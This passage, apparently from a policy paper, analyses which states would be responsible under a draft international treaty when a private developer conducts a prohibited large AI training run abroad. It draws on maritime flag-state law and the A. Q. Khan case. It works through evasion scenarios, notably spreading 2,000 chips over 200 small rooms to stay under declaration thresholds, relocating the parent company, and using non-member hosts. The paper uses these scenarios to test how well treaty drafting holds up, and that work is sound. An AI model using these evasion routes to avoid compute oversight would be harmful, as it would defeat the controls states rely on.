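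Under the same rule, a host state in the running case could not ignore a warning about the second data center. But three prohibited runs in a year would not be enough to hold it responsible, which seems too lenient when each run may leave a dangerous model behind.

A flag state can also remove a ship from its register. The *Thunder*, notorious for poaching toothfish in the Southern Ocean, sank off São Tomé four days after the opinion, with activists' ships still following it after 110 days. Nigeria had struck the *Thunder* from its register shortly before, so the ship no longer had a flag state. São Tomé convicted the captain and two engineers, and Spain later fined a Spanish businessman and a company linked to the ship more than 8 million euros. Spanish law reaches Spaniards who profit from illegal fishing under any flag. This supports giving an AI developer's home state a duty over the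 developer's runs abroad, since that state could still act after a host state had denied responsibility for a run.

Ports can enforce safety rules on ships whose flag states enforce them poorly. Since 1982, a group of mostly European port authorities has inspected visiting ships for safety and detained the dangerous ones. It publishes a blacklist of flags whose ships it detains too often. Those ships face more inspections and, after repeated detentions, a ban from the ports. Detentions fell from 9.5 percent of inspections in 2000 to 4.7 percent in 2005, and Cyprus and Malta left the blacklist around the time they joined the EU.

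The inspections probably caused some of this improvement. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspection records and found roughly 60 percent fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Part of the drop could be chance, because a ship that does unusually badly at one inspection will tend to do better at the next. New safety rules and the scrapping of old ships must have helped too. Some owners also avoid inspections by going elsewhere. Since 2022, hundreds of aging tankers have carried Russian oil under lax or fake flags, mostly between ports where nobody will detain them.

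The EU can ban fish imports from countries that tolerate illegal fishing. Belize and Sri Lanka reformed their controls, and the EU lifted their bans. Cambodia's ban was still in place more than a decade later. This pressure works on states that want access to the market. Restricting access to AI chips may work better than banning fish imports, since few companies make the chips and almost every large developer needs them.

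### The running case under each rule

The table below assumes that the developer is private, that it declares nothing, and that no government knew about the run or looked very hard. It applies the rules to the original case and three variants:

- Host B is outside the agreement.
- The developer and its parent company have moved, executives included, to a state outside the agreement.
- No site exceeds any threshold, because the developer spreads its 2,000 chips over 200 small rooms, half in each host state. Ten chips are fewer than the 16 that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows outside declared sites. In 23 days they perform about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the approval threshold of 10^22.

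Slow connections between the rooms would make training somewhat less efficient. With the 16 percent loss that Prime Intellect measured, the whole run would still reach about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the ban's limit.

| Rule | Original case | Host B outside | Parent outside | 200 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host answers if it knew (*Corfu Channel*) | None | None | None | None |
| Host must find and approve large runs | A and B | A | A and B | Probably none |
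| Home state must police its companies everywhere | Home | Home | None | Home |
| State answers if it ran or directed the training | None | None | None | None |
| State answers for helping or joining another state's violation | None | None | None | None |
| State must not permit runs in its "jurisdiction" | Five or none | Four or none | Four or none | Five or none |
| State with influence must prevent a run it should have foreseen | None before a warning, then home, A and B | None before a warning, then home and A | None before a warning, then A and B | None before a warning, then home, A and B |
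| Hosts at fault share liability for damage | None until damage, then A and B | None, as only A is at fault | None until damage, then A and B | Probably none |
| "Training state", adapted from space law | A and B | A | A and B | A and B |
| One state registers or sponsors the run first | None | None | None | None |
| If nobody registers, every connected state answers unless it took reasonable steps | Up to five | Up to four | Up to four | Home, perhaps others |
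| States agree on one, or all answer | One or five | One or four | One or four | One or five |
| Rules aimed at companies (US chip exports, the EU representative) | None | None | None | None |

Some rules hold none of the states accountable. No host knew about the run, and no government directed it. No other state committed a violation that the hosts could have assisted, and the hosts' own failures are separate, so neither took part in the other's. A developer that is hiding a run will not ask a state to register it. The rules for companies were not designed to assign responsibility to a state.

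A duty on host states to find large training runs works when the chips are in one big building, but works badly when they are spread across 200 rooms. The linked rooms would still count as one illegal cluster, but officials who visited one of them would find only ten chips. A chip registry might make the rule workable by showing where chips were delivered. Under the version based on space law, the hosts are responsible anyway, because responsibility depends only on where the run took place. This makes the rule reliable but rather unfair to hosts that had no reason to suspect a run.

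By contrast, moving the company weakens the home-state duty, but splitting the run does not, since one company still pays for all 200 rooms. If only the parent moves and the developer keeps a real headquarters in the home state, the test in the US chip rules would still cover the developer.

The word "jurisdiction" gives the least predictable result because the draft doesn't define it. The duty based on influence gives a clearer answer, but only after a warning, when the hosts can cut the power and the home state can give orders to the directors. Shared liability arises only once there is damage, and because host B is outside the treaty, there is no second host at fault to share it.

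The last two treaty rules on sharing identify an accountable state in every column because they put the burden on the states. Each state must show what it did to prevent the run, or help choose one of them to answer for it.

A treaty with only the host's duty and the home state's duty would also leave at least one state responsible in all four columns. To escape both duties, the developer would have to move its headquarters to a state outside the treaty and also either hide its chips in small rooms or use hosts outside the treaty. This is possible, but it costs more and involves more people who could reveal the run. Even then, the rule for unregistered runs could apply to the staff state and to the owner state, whose company rented out 2,000 chips without finding out who was using them.

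### Three different gaps

People who say that dispersal leaves nobody accountable may mean any of three things, and the remedies are different.

If the developer, the chips and the staff were all in countries outside the treaty, no state would be bound, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not agreed to it. This was part of the difficulty with Pakistan. Treaty members can, however, promise not to sell chips to such states or rent computing power to their companies. The Security Council could also pass a resolution like Resolution 1540 for large training runs, but it would first have to find a threat to peace, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto the resolution.

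Non-members matter a good deal to the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The researchers propose offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing sanctions if that fails. They expect nearly every state to join a coalition led by Washington and Beijing. That may be optimistic, because a country that stays out could attract every developer that wants to leave, and treaty drafting can only partly address this.

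**No state is proven responsible.** In this case the law applies, but the evidence is missing or is held in fifteen countries that do not respond to requests for it. Pakistan let foreign investigators send A. Q. Khan written questions but never let them question him in person. Better treaty drafting can close most of this gap by requiring states to keep records, admit inspectors and explain unregistered runs. An accuser would then only have to prove that officials had skipped a required step, though it would still be hard to show that a government had ordered the run.

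**Nobody will confront the responsible state.** American intelligence had followed Khan for more than two decades, but Washington kept putting short-term relations with Pakistan first, the Arms Control Association argues in *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*. More evidence would not have changed much. Under the current draft of the AI treaty, the United States and China could block a ruling against themselves, and smaller members might hesitate to accuse the country that supplies their chips.

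The drafting of an agreement helps least when a government would have to risk an alliance or a trade deal over a $2.2 million training run, because no wording can make it take that risk. The agreement can still let inspectors publish facts without the accused state's permission. It can also make mild measures such as extra inspections automatic, so that no government has to demand them.

### Whether stopping the run is enough

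One might reply that naming a state is a distraction because the danger comes from the model, and the urgent tasks are to cut the power, delete the copies and punish the people who trained it. The Khan case gives this some support. The seizure of one ship and Libya's decision to cooperate broke up the network, although no court ever held Pakistan responsible. Similarly, port inspectors who find a cracked hull on a Panamanian ship keep it in port until it is fixed, without suing Panama.

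This is right about the order of events. In the running case, a warning at the end of the tenth day leaves less than five days before the run crosses the limit, and no legal argument about the home state should delay the power cut.

But punishing the firm usually falls to a state. Suppose the developer expects to make $20 million from the model after paying for the computing, and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If it could keep the profit even when caught, a fine would have to exceed $40 million to make the run unprofitable on average. The host states have almost nothing to seize, because the chips belong to another company. The developer's money and directors are in the home state. If that state's government faces no consequences for inaction, it may value a successful AI company more than a fine.

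The Khan prosecutions had much the same outcome. Malaysia had no suitable export law and never tried SCOPE's directors, and several governments preferred to protect their intelligence secrets. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US official, told the House committee that the sentences were too light to be an adequate deterrent. If a treaty punished only companies, each government would have a reason to leave the unpopular work of policing them to others.

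A compromise could be modeled on the port blacklist. A flag state can be blacklisted without proof that its officials did anything wrong, and its shipowners then lose time and money until the state improves. An AI inspectorate could similarly publish how often it finds undeclared clusters in each host state and how often companies from each home state are found using them. States with poor records would face more inspections and slower approval of chip imports. This would give a government a reason to police its firms even if no accuser could win a case against the government itself. The pressure would be immediate for Malaysia but very weak for the United States, which controls much of the chip supply.
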